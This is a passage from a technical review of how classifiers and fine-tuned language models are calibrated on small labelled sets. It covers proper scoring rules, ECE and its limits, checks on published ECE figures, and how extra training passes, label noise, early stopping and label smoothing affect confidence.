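Ferrer and Ramos judge probabilities by the decisions people make with them. Suppose a hospital pays 1 unit to have a human check a diagnosis code and loses 10 units for each wrong code that nobody checks. If the probabilities are right, the cheapest policy is to check every code with a confidence below 0.9. A model's score is the cost of following that policy with its probabilities. Log loss and the Brier score each average these costs over many possible cost ratios, but the Brier score gives less weight to cases where one mistake costs far more than another. The error rate is also a proper score, but it covers only the case where all mistakes cost the same, and it treats a confidence of 0.6 the same as one of 0.99.

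Ferrer and Ramos conclude from this that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful probabilities, and that calibration metrics should not be used to choose between models. The usual practice of reporting ECE with accuracy doesn't show which model is better when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. Estienne and colleagues point to such a conflict in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues. On one set of trivia questions, the paper's new methods had the best ECE, but the original probabilities had the best Brier score. The new methods had improved calibration but made it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones.

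Evidence from image models supports giving accuracy more weight than small differences in ECE. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares two networks on a task in which the user can ignore an uncertain prediction for a fixed penalty. One network had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user ignored more than about 70% of its predictions. The ECE difference was tiny, though, so this is weak evidence about models trained on few labels, whose ECEs can differ by 0.2 or more.

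The main defence of calibration metrics is that they show which models recalibration would improve. Since recalibration is often easy, ranking models by log loss beforehand can discard the one that would be best afterwards. Ferrer and Ramos accept using calibration error to diagnose models during development, but would judge the recalibrated model by its proper score. They also say that calibration figures have no practical role once nobody can change the system, which seems too strong. A user who knows that answers marked 95% are right only 80% of the time can recalibrate by hand, by discounting them.

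### Relative calibration loss and the DBPedia case

For diagnosis, Ferrer and Ramos recommend calibration loss, the amount by which log loss falls after recalibration. It follows from splitting a proper score into two parts. One part is miscalibration, which a correction can remove. The other reflects how well the model's output separates the classes. Relative calibration loss expresses the removable part as a share of the total:

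$$\text{RCL} = \frac{L(q) - L(\tilde{q})}{L(q)}, \qquad \tilde{q} = \text{softmax}(\alpha \log q + \beta),$$

where L is the log loss, q the model's probabilities and q̃ the corrected ones. The number α rescales all the log probabilities, as temperature scaling does, and β shifts each label up or down. For the message filter, correcting the two probabilities lowers the log loss from 0.174 to 0.146, so 16% of the original loss was miscalibration.

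Estienne and colleagues computed ECE and relative calibration loss for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They tested it on DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories. Without any adaptation, the model chose the wrong category for about half the articles. Its relative calibration loss was 0.52, meaning that miscalibration accounted for 52% of the log loss, though its ECE of 0.13 might look tolerable. Estienne and colleagues suggest that the two measures differ because ECE isn't normalised and because sorting predictions into bins is a poor form of recalibration.

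It probably also matters that ECE ignores the probabilities of the labels the model didn't choose. If the model chooses "Company" with 60% confidence and the article is about a school, ECE is the same whether "Educational Institution" had 30% or 0.01%. The model's NCE was 2.01, which for 14 categories of similar size means a log loss of a little over 5, or a typical probability of about 0.5% for the true category. Guessing evenly would give it 7%.

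The true share may be larger than 52%. In the same experiments, a correction of the same form, fitted on only 56 training examples, lowered the model's NCE from 2.01 to 0.38, a fall of 81%. A correction fitted to the test set, as in the calculation of relative calibration loss, should lower it at least as much. The two results are inconsistent, but both mean that the probabilities were much worse than one would expect from an ECE of 0.13.

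Fitting the correction to the test set also inflates calibration loss. In theory, fitting k free parameters lowers the average log loss on n items by about k/(2n), even if the model was already calibrated. With 14 parameters and the 700 DBPedia test items, this is 0.01, which is negligible next to a log loss of 5 but roughly a fifth of the log loss of Estienne and colleagues' best fine-tuned models on this task. It is safer to fit the correction on one half of the test set, measure the change in log loss on the other half, and then repeat with the halves swapped.

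### Checking whether a published ECE is possible

In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning with few labels. They used Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters, with 50 training examples on six tasks and 800 on the seventh. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, they report an accuracy of 94.67% and an ECE of 0.907 for the model without examples.

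That figure is too high for a two-label task. With probabilities normalised over two labels, the confidence in the chosen label lies between 0.5 and 1. A right answer can add at most 0.5 to the average gap, and a wrong one at most 1. For accuracy a, the largest possible ECE is therefore

$$0.5\,a + (1-a) = 1 - \frac{a}{2},$$

which is 0.53 here. Even this would require the model to give every right answer 50% confidence and every wrong answer 100%.

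Before rejecting such a number, a reader should look for another definition of ECE in the appendix and in the published version. Li and colleagues define ECE by the usual formula with ten bins, and their full results repeat the value as 0.9069. The probabilities might also be raw string probabilities, which can be far below 0.5. The log loss in the same results makes it possible to test this. Let t be the probability of the true label. For a right answer, the distance between the outcome and the confidence is exactly 1 − t. For a wrong answer, the confidence is at most 1 − t, because all the probabilities together can't exceed one. It follows that

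$$\text{ECE} \le 1 - \text{mean}(t) \le 1 - e^{-\text{log loss}}.$$

If the reported log loss of 0.147 is right, the ECE can't exceed 0.14, whether or not the probabilities are normalised. This test also rules out the reported ECEs on RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but not those on the other five tasks.

The calculation probably used the probability of the rejected label instead of the predicted one. A mean "confidence" of 0.04 would produce an ECE of 0.907 at this accuracy. With two labels, the predicted label's probability can't be that low, but 0.04 is plausible for the rejected label. If so, the real mean confidence was about 0.96, and the model was overconfident by only about one percentage point.

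*The Reliability Paradox*, by Bihani and Rayz, reports ECEs that are possible but very unlikely. They fine-tuned five text encoders on eight tasks and found ECEs of 0.44 to 0.47 on SST-2, with F1 scores of roughly 90 to 95. At 95% accuracy, an ECE of 0.47 would require a mean confidence of no more than 0.56 in the right answers, which is hard to believe of fine-tuned models. The ECEs are close to half the accuracy, as they would be if the program calculating them always used the probability of the same label. This weakens the paper's main conclusion, that models which rely more on superficial cues appear better calibrated, because most of the high ECEs come from two-label tasks. The paper is still right to warn that a model can have a low ECE on familiar data because a word such as "President" usually indicates world news, and then fail on articles where it doesn't.

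### What the log losses show instead

The log losses Li and colleagues report don't depend on the faulty ECEs. They compared four ways of using the same model: prompting without examples, prompting with three in-context examples, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with three in-context examples in every prompt. The table's last column gives the log loss from assigning every label the same probability.

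| Task | No examples | In-context examples | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with in-context examples | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, reviews, 2 labels | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| RTE, inference, 2 labels | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| SST-5, reviews, 5 labels | 1.18 | 1.23 | 3.20 | 2.34 | 1.61 |
| Hate speech, 3 labels | 1.38 | 1.21 | 4.47 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| ANLI, harder inference, 3 labels | 4.75 | 3.90 | 2.26 | 1.92 | 1.10 |
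| Manifestos, party programmes, 8 labels | 3.73 | 3.94 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| NLU++, bank customers' requests, yes or no for each intent | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning with in-context examples gave a worse log loss than in-context examples alone on SST-2 and SST-5, and a better one on NLU++ and Manifestos. On SST-2 the log loss doubled while accuracy hardly changed (95.2% and 95.6%), so the fine-tuned model must have become more confident in its mistakes. On SST-5 accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, but the log loss nearly doubled and became worse than if every class had been given equal probability. On NLU++ and Manifestos the F1 score roughly doubled, which outweighed any added overconfidence, though the log loss on Manifestos was still barely better than with equal probabilities.

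Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a dataset was part of Flan-T5's instruction training, and recommend prompting for familiar tasks and fine-tuning for new ones. The log losses only partly fit this explanation. Fine-tuning improved log loss on ANLI, even though ANLI was in the instruction training. On hate speech, which was new to the model, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 40% to 61% but made log loss worse. The hate speech log loss also varied greatly across three runs, with a mean of 2.08 and a spread of 1.62. The training procedure may have contributed to the overconfidence, because Li and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy or F1, and neither worsens when a model becomes more confident in its errors.

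Li and colleagues also tested a method that needs no extra labels. They ran each text through the model with several prompts or sets of in-context examples, took the highest probability that each label received, and rescaled these to sum to one. This made the probabilities less extreme and, by their figures, reduced ECE by 43% on average. On hate speech, varying both the prompts and the examples lowered the ECE of the model fine-tuned with in-context examples from 0.25 to 0.12. Temperature scaling with labelled data did better in most of their direct comparisons. On SST-5, it reduced the ordinary fine-tuned model's ECE from 0.43 to 0.08 in a single run, whereas combining prompts reduced it from 0.40 to 0.30.

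## Fine-tuned classifiers as the training set shrinks

A classifier fine-tuned on fewer examples makes more mistakes, so its maximum possible calibration error is higher. How close it comes to that maximum depends largely on how long training continues after it has fitted the examples.

### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Take a task with two labels, and let m be the logit of the true label minus the logit of the other. If training multiplies every logit by a factor s, the log loss on one example becomes

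$$\text{loss} = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{-s\,m}\bigr).$$

As s grows, the loss on a correctly classified example (positive m) falls towards zero, while the loss on a misclassified one (negative m) eventually grows in proportion to s. If the network still misclassifies some training examples, there is therefore a best value of s, beyond which the loss rises more on those examples than it falls on the others. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits always lower the training loss.

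Suppose a classifier gets all its training examples right but only 85% of new texts, and its two logits always differ by the same amount.

| Difference between logits | Confidence | Training log loss | Log loss on new texts | ECE on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.463 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.427 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.618 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.200 | 0.15 |

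Accuracy on new texts is 85% in every row. The log loss on new texts is lowest at a difference of 1.73, where confidence is also 85%, but the training loss has no minimum there.

In the last row, ECE has almost reached the error rate. If a model's confidence is at least as high as its accuracy in every bin, its ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so it cannot exceed the error rate. An underconfident model can have an ECE above its error rate.

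Real training runs usually end below the ceiling because the growth slows. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true label's logit has magnitude one minus that label's probability. It falls from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%, so each further step adds less.

Carrell and colleagues followed this process in an image network trained from scratch on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks. During the first thousand or so updates, ECE on new images stayed below 5% while the error rate was still above 20%. The error rate then kept falling, but ECE rose. By about 4,000 updates, the network put most images in the top confidence bin, and ECE was close to the error rate. A network trained on new images in every pass had an ECE at or below about 5% over a wide range of error rates.

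### Overconfidence without a perfect fit

A model can be overconfident even if it is too small to fit its whole training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that plain logistic regression is overconfident even when there are many more examples than features and the labels follow a logistic model.

They assume d normally distributed features and true weights w*, and estimate weights ŵ from n examples without any penalty on large weights. As d and n grow together at a small fixed ratio, every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1 is too high by roughly a positive constant times d/n. The reason lies in how often the label is 1 when the model gives it probability p:

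$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{stated } p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert \cos\theta}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \lVert w^*\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

where σ is the logistic function, θ the angle between the true and estimated weights, and Z a standard normal variable. Estimation error lengthens ŵ and turns it away from w*. The fraction in front of the stated log-odds then falls below one, so the true log-odds are smaller on average than the stated ones. The Z term stands for the part of the true signal that the estimate misses. Averaging over it lowers the probability further, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1.

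Overconfidence is much greater with fewer training examples. Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 features and true weights of length 1. In that setting, a stated 80% is about 1.5 points too high with 10,000 examples and a little over 6 points too high with 2,000, by their approximations. The simulated gap was larger still with 400. The theorem assumes normally distributed features, but they also found overconfidence when they fitted logistic regression to 25,000 real images with 3,072 features each.

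A small fine-tuning project has even fewer examples per weight. The text encoder ModernBERT-large represents a text by 1,024 numbers. With 500 labelled texts, a linear output layer on those numbers has more weights than examples and can normally fit every label, even if the rest of the network stays fixed. Bai and colleagues note that unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution and its weights grow without limit. Good pre-trained features reduce errors on new texts, which lowers the limit on how overconfident the classifier can be, but they don't stop the weights from growing.

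Penalising large weights prevents overconfidence, but the penalty can be too strong. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) found that unpenalised logistic regression was most overconfident with few examples per feature, and that increasing the penalty eventually made it underconfident. The penalty that minimised loss on new data gave better calibration than the one that minimised errors, especially when examples were scarce. Log loss on held-out examples is therefore a better criterion than accuracy for choosing a penalty or a stopping point.

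### From 143 to 2,818 training rows

Khan and Misri's *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* gives recent measurements from fine-tuning Laya, a pre-trained text classifier built on ModernBERT-large with about 395 million parameters. Laya takes a message, a question and its possible answers, and gives each answer a probability in one pass. The tasks include routing support messages, identifying hardware faults and rating urgency.

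The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote all the messages. Khan and Misri kept a message only if the same model, shown it again without the intended answer, chose that answer. They then trained Laya on nested subsets of 2,818 rows, with four passes over each subset, and tested it on 1,065 other messages. They computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. In every run, the training program held back a tenth of the rows to fit temperatures, so all the ECEs below are for probabilities it had already corrected.

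| Training rows | Runs | Weight updates | Error rate | ECE | Error rate of a word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 | 12 | 25.7% | 6.7% | 47.4% |
| 281 | 1 | 16 | 25.4% | 9.6% | 38.2% |
| 564 | 2 | 32 | 20.2% | 4.1% | 28.7% |
| 987 | 1 | 56 | 17.3% | 5.2% | 22.2% |
| 1,413 | 2 | 80 | 15.2% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
| 2,108 | 1 | 120 | 13.0% | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 13.1% | 7.0% | 14.1% |

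The error rate almost halved between the smallest and largest training sets, but ECE showed no steady trend. Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The ECE of 4.1% at 564 rows averages two runs, at 5.3% and 3.0%, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 2% to 3% on a test set of this size. ECE was more consistent across the four runs on all the data, at 6.6% to 7.3%, and higher in each than in either run on 564 rows. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 143 rows and by 6.6 points with 2,818.

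### Fewer examples, more passes and a smaller calibration set

These results don't contradict the logit-growth mechanism, because the smallest training sets also had the shortest training. Laya's training program updated the weights once for every 64 rows, so four passes over 143 rows amounted to only 12 updates. The number of updates is roughly

$$\text{updates} \approx \frac{\text{passes} \times \text{rows}}{64}.$$

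Training on fewer rows means either making fewer updates or passing over each row more times. Khan and Misri tested the difference by training on the two smaller sets below for about as many updates as they used on the full set. All the runs in this table use the same random seed.

| Training rows | Passes | Updates | Rows held back for temperatures | Error rate | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
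|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 281 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 55% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 56 | 21.3% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 56 | 19.4% | 13.1% | 68% |
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 25.7% | 6.7% | 26% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 14 | 23.8% | 20.6% | 87% |

With four passes over the training data, having fewer rows did not raise ECE. With about 160 updates, ECE rose from 7.2% to 13.1% and then 20.6% as the number of rows fell. After 54 passes over 143 rows, ECE was close to its ceiling of 23.8%. If Laya was overconfident in every bin of that run, its mean confidence was about 97%, while its accuracy was 76%.

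Extra passes over the training data are the best-supported cause of the increase in ECE, because the runs compared at each size used the same training rows and held-out set. The number of distinct examples also matters, since it largely determines the error rate, which limits how high ECE can go. In these runs, however, the number of examples affected ECE only when training continued for long enough.

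The experiment can't show how much the shrinking calibration set contributed to the calibration error. With 143 rows, the program had only 14 examples to fit a separate temperature for each type of question. A poor fit may have left the probabilities too high or made them worse, and Khan and Misri don't report ECE before the correction. To isolate this effect, a team could keep one trained network fixed and fit its temperatures on 14, 56 and 281 labelled examples not used to train it.

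The longer training raised accuracy by only 1.9 points at both sizes, and neither gain was statistically significant. At 564 rows, a second ordinary run with four passes was slightly more accurate than the run with 20. A team with a few hundred labels should therefore start with a short run and train longer only if held-out results clearly improve. If longer training does make the classifier usefully more accurate, a team with enough labels can still recalibrate it afterwards.

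The study may make small training sets look better than they would elsewhere. Laya already answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, so 143 rows only adapted it to the task, whereas most projects start with an untrained output layer. Its training program uses a loss designed to help calibration instead of plain log loss, and the training and test messages are synthetic and come from the same generator. Each of the longer runs also used only one seed. The rise in ECE with extra passes is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size may differ for another model or for messages from real customers.

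### When wrong labels cause underconfidence

Small labelled sets often contain wrong labels, which can reverse the direction of miscalibration. Khan and Misri deliberately changed some labels in the full training set and tested Laya against the unchanged test labels.

| Labels changed | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | 6.4% |
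| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | 24.4% |
| 20%, to an easily confused answer | 79.4% | 72.2% | 8.9% |

Laya was underconfident in every run with changed labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that matches the labels in its training set gives the right answer a probability of at most about 80%. It can still rank the right answer first, because the wrong labels are spread over several alternatives. The program also fitted its temperatures on held-out rows with the same share of wrong labels, which would lower confidence too. The study can't separate the two effects.

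The training loss doesn't push logits to grow without limit while the network's predictions still differ from some of its training labels. Khan and Misri didn't measure whether Laya had memorised the wrong labels, but four passes were probably too few for that. With many more, the network might memorise them and become overconfident again.

The right correction depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not show. Laya was overconfident when trained on clean labels and underconfident when 10% of them were changed, but its ECE was almost the same. Lowering its confidence would have made the second model's calibration worse. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy on correctly labelled examples shows the direction of the error. If those examples have the same label errors as the training data, an underconfident model can appear well calibrated.

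A simpler classifier in the same study, a logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences, was also miscalibrated. Its ECE was 12.3% with 143 training rows and 15.9% with the full 2,818, although its error rate fell from 47.4% to 14.1%. A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE higher than its error rate, so with the full training set this one must have been underconfident on at least some of its predictions, probably because its software penalises large weights. A small, older type of model can therefore be poorly calibrated even when it is nearly as accurate as a large network.

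### Earlier experiments with text classifiers

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, varied training set size much further. They fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa on four tasks with zero to 1,024 examples per label (up to 8,192 for sentence inference) and repeated each size five times. The models chose a label by filling in a blank, as in "It was ___" for a film review, so they could use their pre-training even without labelled examples.

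While accuracy was still improving, ECE went up and down as the training set grew. It fell when accuracy rose faster than confidence, and rose when confidence rose faster. As the training set grew from very few examples, T5's confidence dropped at first, whereas RoBERTa's rose more or less throughout. With so few labels, the number of examples alone is not enough to predict whether ECE will rise or fall, or by how much.

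After accuracy levelled off, further training steps kept raising confidence, and ECE rose with it. Adding trainable parameters had the same effect when Chen and colleagues used adapters, which are small modules inserted into an otherwise fixed network. Larger models were better calibrated where the extra size improved accuracy, as with T5 on film reviews and sentence inference. On Yahoo questions, where accuracy had stopped improving, larger models were more confident and had a higher ECE.

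RoBERTa was overconfident even after training on 48,000 online comments. It identified toxic comments with 86.9% accuracy, but its mean confidence was 98.2%. Its ECE was 10.1%, about three quarters of its error rate. Its confidence averaged 93% when it was wrong, so sending only low-confidence comments to a human would have missed most of the mistakes.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, found another drawback of more training data. They trained models on 1,000 to 15,000 texts in English, Danish or Finnish and measured how well each model's uncertainty tracked its loss. On Danish tweets, which differed from the news in the training data, uncertainty tracked loss best in the models with the least training data. This result concerns how well uncertainty ranks predictions, not calibration error, which they report only for the largest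 training sets. They suggest that fine-tuning gradually erases features that would help a pre-trained model recognise unfamiliar text.

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether preventing this kind of forgetting improves calibration. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was fairly well calibrated at predicting hidden words, with an ECE of 2.7% to 7.5% on seven collections of text. They then fine-tuned it to recognise questions with the same meaning. After three passes over the training data, its confidence was nearly 100% even on Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task.

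They compared full fine-tuning with several methods that keep the network closer to its pre-trained state. One method penalises distance from the original weights, and another, Mixout, randomly restores some of those weights during training. Joint training adds the loss from the pre-training task, predicting hidden words, to the classification loss. The table gives ECE on test data from the same source as the training data.

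| Method | Sentence inference (SNLI) | Matching questions (QQP) | Choosing a continuation (SWAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21% | 2.44% | 1.38% |
| Adapters | 1.32% | 1.37% | 3.25% |
| LoRA | 1.28% | 1.05% | 5.12% |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 1.71% | 1.25% | 1.29% |
| Mixout | 1.70% | 1.17% | 0.78% |
| Joint training on the task's own texts | 0.67% | 0.57% | 0.91% |

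Joint training had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on all three tasks, and its accuracy was at most 0.9 points lower. LoRA and adapters had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on two tasks but a higher one on SWAG, where LoRA's accuracy was also four points lower.

The table is weaker evidence for a project with 300 labels, because He and colleagues used full-size training sets and made only three passes over them. In that setup, full fine-tuning left so little calibration error that the improvements were at most about two percentage points. Joint training could still suit a small project, because the team can use any unlabelled texts it has to train the model to predict hidden words. But it adds settings to tune, and He and colleagues chose theirs on a separate validation set for each task. A team with few labels would have to set some aside for tuning or reuse settings from another task.

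Fine-tuned classifiers can still be better calibrated than prompted language models. Henning and colleagues compared the two on news articles that can each have several labels, and included similar labelled articles in the language models' prompts. The fine-tuned classifiers had better classification scores and lower calibration error on both rare and common labels, even after 50 passes over the training data.

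## Text generators fine-tuned on small labelled sets

A team can also fine-tune a language model to write the label itself, such as "Sports" after a news article. Training then minimises log loss on the tokens of the label. The loss on a label string a for the true label y splits into two parts:

$$-\ln P_{\text{LM}}(a \mid p) = -\ln P_{\text{task}}(y \mid x) \; - \; \ln S,$$

where P_task is the renormalised label probability and S is the total probability on all the allowed labels. In the earlier film review, "positive" had a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, so S is 0.40. If the review is positive, the loss is 1.204, of which 0.288 comes from the choice between the two labels and 0.916 from the probability on other words.

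A language model learns the expected answer format early in fine-tuning, which brings S close to 1. The remaining loss is the log loss of an ordinary classifier. Once the model gets every training example right, it can keep lowering that loss by raising its confidence, as fine-tuned classifiers do.

### Two models on five tasks

Estienne and colleagues measured the effect on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The models classified film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News), encyclopedia articles (DBPedia), newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) and questions from bank customers (Banking77). Each task had training sets of five sizes, doubling from one to the next. The smallest Banking77 set had 154 examples for 77 labels, so a random draw would leave about ten labels with no examples.

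They trained with LoRA until the training loss stopped falling, using one learning rate for all tasks and sizes. In the previous section's runs with four passes over the data, by contrast, small training sets also meant short training. Full fine-tuning gave extremely poor results on the smallest sets and no advantage on the largest.

The table gives the median NCE over several random draws of the training examples, with the normalised error rate in brackets. The normalised error rate is the error rate divided by the error rate of always choosing the most common label.

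| Task and number of labels | Fewest and most examples | Llama, no fine-tuning | Llama, fewest | Llama, most | Qwen, no fine-tuning | Qwen, fewest | Qwen, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 2 | 32 and 512 | 0.80 (0.54) | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.68 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.10) |
| AG News, 4 | 32 and 512 | 1.49 (0.60) | 0.46 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.13) | 0.78 (0.27) | 0.34 (0.15) | 0.38 (0.10) |
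| DBPedia, 14 | 56 and 896 | 2.01 (0.58) | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.01) | 2.22 (0.39) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 | 80 and 1,280 | 1.09 (0.61) | 0.88 (0.50) | 0.57 (0.32) | 1.82 (0.80) | 0.68 (0.40) | 0.49 (0.27) |
| Banking77, 77 | 154 and 2,464 | 2.24 (0.88) | 1.05 (0.46) | 0.13 (0.13) | 3.62 (0.86) | 0.84 (0.38) | 0.12 (0.11) |

Before fine-tuning, both models chose labels better than chance on every task, but seven of the ten NCE values were above 1.0, which means that using the class frequencies as probabilities would have given a lower log loss in those cases. The larger model did not avoid this problem. Qwen's NCE of 3.62 on Banking77 corresponds to a log loss of about 15, so it typically gave the right label a probability of less than one in a million.

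Even the smallest training set lowered NCE in eight of the ten cases. Most of the drop on DBPedia came from the first 56 examples, about four per category. Llama's error rate there was already around 4%, so there were few mistakes on which it could be overconfident. On Banking77, NCE fell by a factor of eight between the smallest and largest sets, and the error rate also fell steeply.

### Right labels with useless probabilities

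Both exceptions were on SST-2. Fine-tuning on 32 reviews cut Llama's error rate from about 27% to 9%, but its NCE rose from 0.80 to 1.00, which means that by log loss its probabilities were no better than always predicting the class frequencies.

A model that is right 91% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 91% has an NCE of about 0.44. To reach 1.00 at the same accuracy, Llama must have given its wrong answers extremely high confidence. If its right answers added almost nothing to the loss, its wrong ones had an average log loss of 7.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05% for the true label. Training on 512 reviews lowered NCE to 0.68, still well above the 0.38 expected at that error rate from a constant confidence equal to the accuracy. Fitting a single temperature after training removed much of the excess, lowering the NCE with 32 reviews to 0.60.

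Fine-tuning on the 32 reviews left Qwen's error rate unchanged and raised its NCE from 0.32 to 0.45. If a prompted model already does a task well, a team should therefore check log loss as well as accuracy before replacing it with a fine-tuned one. On AG News, Qwen's error rate fell by a third between 32 and 512 examples, while its NCE rose from 0.34 to 0.38. More data can improve the predicted labels without improving the probabilities if each run continues until the training loss has converged.

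### Early stopping and label smoothing

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to developers stopping training before the loss on held-out text rises. People training classifiers, by contrast, often continue for as long as the error rate falls. Fine-tuning a language model until its training loss converges loses the benefit of stopping early.

Estienne and colleagues tested early stopping in two stages. They first trained on 70% of the examples and noted the training step at which log loss on the other 30% was lowest. They then trained a new model on all the examples for that many steps, which gave clearly better NCE than keeping the first model. The table shows the results for the smallest training sets, again with normalised error rates in brackets.

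| Task | Llama, trained to convergence | Llama, stopped early | Qwen, trained to convergence | Qwen, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.70 (0.21) | 0.45 (0.11) | 0.44 (0.12) |
| AG News | 0.46 (0.17) | 0.42 (0.22) | 0.34 (0.15) | 0.31 (0.19) |
| DBPedia | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.03) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.88 (0.50) | 0.63 (0.49) | 0.68 (0.40) | 0.49 (0.39) |
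| Banking77 | 1.05 (0.46) | 0.73 (0.53) | 0.84 (0.38) | 0.76 (0.56) |

Early stopping usually improved NCE but often made the predicted labels less accurate. The largest drop in accuracy was for Qwen on Banking77, where the normalised error rate rose from 0.38 to 0.56. The small size of some validation sets may have contributed to this. Holding out 30% of the data left about ten of 32 reviews for validation, and about 46 of 154 bank questions, which is fewer than the number of labels. With 2,464 bank questions, overconfidence was no longer much of a problem, and early stopping made both NCE and the error rate slightly worse.

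The early-stopped models and those trained to convergence had about the same Brier score, so early stopping improved log loss mainly by avoiding a few very confident errors.

Label smoothing trains the model to be less than fully confident. It lowers the target for the correct token from 100% to 1 − λ and spreads the remaining λ evenly over the vocabulary. Estienne and colleagues tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and found that smoothing also improved NCE but not accuracy. No single value was best for every task and training size, so choosing λ would require training several models. A penalty on large weights did not give consistent improvements.

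In a text generator, label smoothing stops the logits from growing without limit, but it does not set a useful ceiling on the label probabilities. The usual reading of λ = 0.1 as "aim for 90% confidence" is therefore wrong here. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the target for any one wrong token is less than one in a million. A model that matched these targets exactly would give the right label a probability above 99.999% after renormalising over two labels.

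### Examples the model already knows

The content of the training examples also affects confidence. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked a model each training question several times before fine-tuning, and labelled the question "known" if the model's answers were right and "unknown" otherwise. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The sets ranged from all unknown to all known, and they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on each.

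Accuracy showed no regular pattern across the six sets, but ECE rose with the share of known questions on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to increase ECE. ECE rose in the same way with Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on mathematical and medical questions, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy plateaued after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions had a mean confidence above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

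Wang and colleagues explain that a model needs few updates to fit answers it could already give, and the remaining updates mainly raise its confidence. Their selection of questions probably contributed too. Training only on questions the model can answer encourages high confidence on every question, but the test set also contains questions it can't answer. Some "unknown" questions may also have had wrong labels, which lower confidence for a different reason.

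This result is a reason for small projects not to clean data by keeping only the examples on which the model agrees with the label. Deleting known examples doesn't reliably help either. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on the science dataset ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA.

They instead kept all the examples and discouraged high confidence only on those the model had already learned:

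$$\text{loss} = \text{log loss} + I \cdot \alpha \cdot L_{\text{cal}},$$

where I is 1 if the example's log loss is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, L_cal is a term that penalises high confidence, such as label smoothing, and α sets its strength. The method updates the threshold as training proceeds. Applying the penalty to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, reduced accuracy.

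Their results on Winogrande, where the model picks one of two words to fill a blank, show how the size of the training set affected ordinary fine-tuning. The same 1,267 test items were used for both training set sizes.

| Model | Error rate, 580 examples | ECE, 580 examples | Error rate, 2,258 examples | ECE, 2,258 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.4% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
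| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
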